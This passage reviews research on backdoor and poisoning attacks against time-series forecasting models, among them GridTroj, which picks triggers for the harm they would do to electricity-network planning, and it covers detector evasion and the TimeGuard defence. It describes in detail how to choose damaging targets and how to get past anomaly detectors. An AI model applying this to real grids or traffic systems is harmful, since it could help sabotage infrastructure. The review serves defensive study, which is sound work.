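The target pattern fills the first 55% of each forecast, so at the longest horizon BadTime steers 396 of the 720 steps. Some of its lead over BackTime probably comes from controlling the training. Even with a random trigger that the researchers never adjusted, BadTime's gap at 96 steps was 0.525. BadTime also describes BackTime as poisoning the windows whose forecasts are closest to the target, which differs from the rule in the original paper, so its version of BackTime may not match the original attack.

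Xiang and colleagues provide better evidence on detection than the earlier studies because they checked that their detectors worked. The detectors, USAD and GDN, scored 0.63 to 1.00 on an obvious disturbance at the trigger's position, but only 0.44 to 0.63 on BadTime's trigger.

Repairing the model takes a lot of clean data. Xiang and colleagues count a backdoor as fully removed when triggered forecasts are as far from the attacker's target pattern as a clean model's. Fine-tuning on 10% of the training data removed 29–65% of the effect, depending on the dataset, and fine-tuning on half of the data removed 86–95%.

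### Harm to an electricity network

The damage a forecast error causes depends on its timing as well as its size. *Mind the Intention* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces GridTroj, an attack that selects its target according to the harm it would do to a local electricity network, whose operator uses solar and wind power forecasts to plan the next day.

GridTroj scales up different parts of the forecast by as much as 30%, runs each version through the planning software and attacks the part that raises the operator's costs most. To choose the pattern, it searches past data for real curves that would have been especially damaging, then adjusts them within physical limits. The trigger can be spread over several days of input because solar output and demand repeat daily. During training, a small network estimates how much harm each forecast error would cause, so that the generator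 favours the most harmful errors when it can't reproduce the pattern exactly.

The tests were entirely simulated. Chen and colleagues used four standard test networks, with 13, 33, 69 and 123 connection points, and a public dataset of solar and wind scenarios. The PatchTST model forecast the next day's solar and wind output in 96 steps of 15 minutes. Software used the forecast to plan the network's operation, and the researchers then calculated how the plan would have performed with the actual output. They did this for three planning tasks, with 200 scenarios for each task on each network.

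The table shows how much worse each plan performed than one based on a perfect forecast, averaged over the four networks.

| Task | Clean model | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control voltage and limit power losses | 11% | 46% | 60% | 87% |
| Minimise operating cost | 1% | 13% | 15% | 19% |
| Do both, and schedule electric-car charging | 3% | 17% | 20% | 28% |

That task's score combines lost power with penalties for unsafe voltages, so the 87% isn't purely a financial loss. Such voltages remained rare, though their share rose from 0.12% to 0.80% in the first task and from 0.14% to 0.48% in the third.

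In one simulated day on the 33-point network, the backdoored model predicted too much solar power. The batteries didn't charge enough beforehand, the operator had to buy electricity at peak prices, and cars lost charging time in the evening. The settings of the voltage equipment didn't change. When Chen and colleagues assumed that the operator couldn't limit car charging, the planning software found no workable plan. They describe this as a severe security failure, but the result comes from a simulation, and they didn't observe a blackout.

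It is unclear how much access an attacker needs to use GridTroj. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's model, but their training procedure updates that model and the trigger generator together. The results may therefore be better than an attacker could achieve by supplying poisoned data alone.

GridTroj also evaded two anomaly detectors, which scored about 0.50 on it, compared with 0.66 and 0.73 on BackTime. A simpler check for physically impossible data can expose the older attacks. BackTime and BadTime sometimes produced data showing solar power at night or wind power that didn't fit the wind speed.

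### Why defences for classifiers transfer poorly

Activation clustering and Neural Cleanse check each possible label in turn, so they can't be applied directly to forecasts, which have no labels. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 other defences to forecasting and found two common reasons why they failed.

An attack on a forecasting model usually changes only some of the variables. If 107 of 358 road sensors carry the trigger, a defence that scores the whole window mostly measures the 251 clean ones. Defences that look for examples a model learns unusually fast or slowly are also hard to apply to forecasting. The loss on poisoned windows soon becomes similar to the loss on clean ones, partly because the windows overlap and many clean ones contain a piece of a trigger or pattern.

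STRIP and two other input tests also did little better than guessing. STRIP took 278 seconds to check 200 traffic inputs that the model alone processed in 2.5 seconds.

### Training on trusted readings

TimeGuard, the defence by Nguyen and colleagues, judges each sensor separately. It trains the model on the loss

Σ m(t, c) · L(t, c) / Σ m(t, c)

where L(t, c) is the forecasting error for sensor c in window t, and m(t, c) is 1 if the defence trusts that sensor's data in that window and 0 if not. A window with 107 poisoned sensors can still contribute the other 251.

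TimeGuard builds its first pool of trusted data with two tests and keeps only what passes both:

- It briefly trains a second model to reconstruct the past from the future, and keeps the 20% of windows with the lowest error. A backdoor links a trigger to a later pattern, but that link need not work in reverse.
- It compares each window with its most similar neighbours and keeps the 20% that differ most from them. Poisoned windows tend to resemble one another.

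The second test rests on a mathematical argument. Under a simplified model of forecasting, Nguyen and colleagues prove that

gap to the attacker's pattern ≤ N · M · ε / (P · exp(−γσ²)) + K · σ

where P is the number of poisoned windows, N the number of other windows, and σ measures how far the triggered input is from the poisoned ones. M limits how far the other windows' futures are from the pattern, ε is the triggered input's greatest similarity to any of them, and γ and K are constants. A small σ makes both terms small, so an attack works best when its poisoned windows are closely alike, and this likeness also gives them away.

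After ten rounds of training on the first pool, TimeGuard gradually expands the pool to half of the data. At each update, it takes the windows that least resemble the untrusted ones and admits those with the lowest forecasting error.

The table shows results on PEMS03, averaged over three forecasting models. A larger gap to the pattern is better for the defender. PDB is a defence that plants its own backdoor during training and needs data known to be clean.

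| Defence | Gap to real future, BackTime | Gap to pattern, BackTime | Gap to pattern, fixed random trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 14.2 | 17.8 |
| Spectral signatures | 18.7 | 15.2 | 18.4 |
| Fine-pruning | 18.7 | 19.7 | 31.6 |
| PDB | 19.0 | 22.4 | 54.7 |
| TimeGuard | 18.0 | 39.3 | 104.7 |

TimeGuard needs no clean data, but training takes about 1.6 times as long. It did less well on ETTm1, where the gap between the forecasts and BackTime's pattern grew only from 0.81 to 1.44, about the same as with PDB. The error on clean inputs also rose by 14%. This gap is an imperfect measure, because a forecast far from the attacker's pattern scores well even if it is equally far from the real traffic.

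Judging each sensor separately was essential. When Nguyen and colleagues scored whole windows instead, BackTime's gap was 14.9, almost the same as with no defence. Removing the two opening tests mattered much less, leaving the gap at 38.6. They also designed a version of BackTime to evade the defence by making its poisoned windows less alike and easier to reconstruct in reverse. Against this version, TimeGuard still increased the gap from 15.3 to 30.6.

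The main tests of TimeGuard cover BackTime, a fixed random trigger and an adapted version of FreqBack, all with the pattern directly after the trigger. They don't include TDBA or GridTroj, which can delay the pattern. This could matter because TimeGuard focuses on the boundary between past and future when it compares windows. A reading five steps beyond that boundary gets 4% of the weight of one at the boundary, so a delayed pattern would contribute less to the score. Nguyen and colleagues report some results against BadTime but leave a full evaluation under its assumptions to future work. TimeGuard has to run during training, so a company that outsources its training to BadTime's attacker couldn't use it.

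### Who could write the trigger

These attacks require access first to the historical data used for training or to the training process, and later to the live readings. A dishonest data supplier, or someone who breaks into the system that collects the readings, might have both. Someone who publishes an altered copy of a traffic dataset would have access only to the training data.

The number of sensors matters most for live access. With BackTime's settings on PEMS03, the attacker has to falsify 107 sensors at once for 20 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could physically control traffic at junctions, but nobody could steer vehicles precisely enough to produce small, exact changes in so many places. Breaking into the central data feed is more plausible. BadTime's trigger needs only two variables. Xiang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could reach these by tampering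 with smart meters or altering their readings in transit.

Electricity networks may be more exposed because households and outside companies run much of the solar, battery and charging equipment. However, Chen and colleagues assume that a separate company manages each data stream or forecasting model and can't see the others' data. An attacker inside one company would then have to find all the variables they need in that company's data.

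Someone who can falsify live readings can also distort a forecast without a backdoor, so a backdoor is useful only if it gives more control or needs smaller changes. Chen and colleagues compared GridTroj with an attack that uses no backdoor. In the car-charging task, that attack made plans 14% worse than perfect, while GridTroj made them 28% worse. But the attack without a backdoor targeted an older type of forecasting model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the backdoor's effect.
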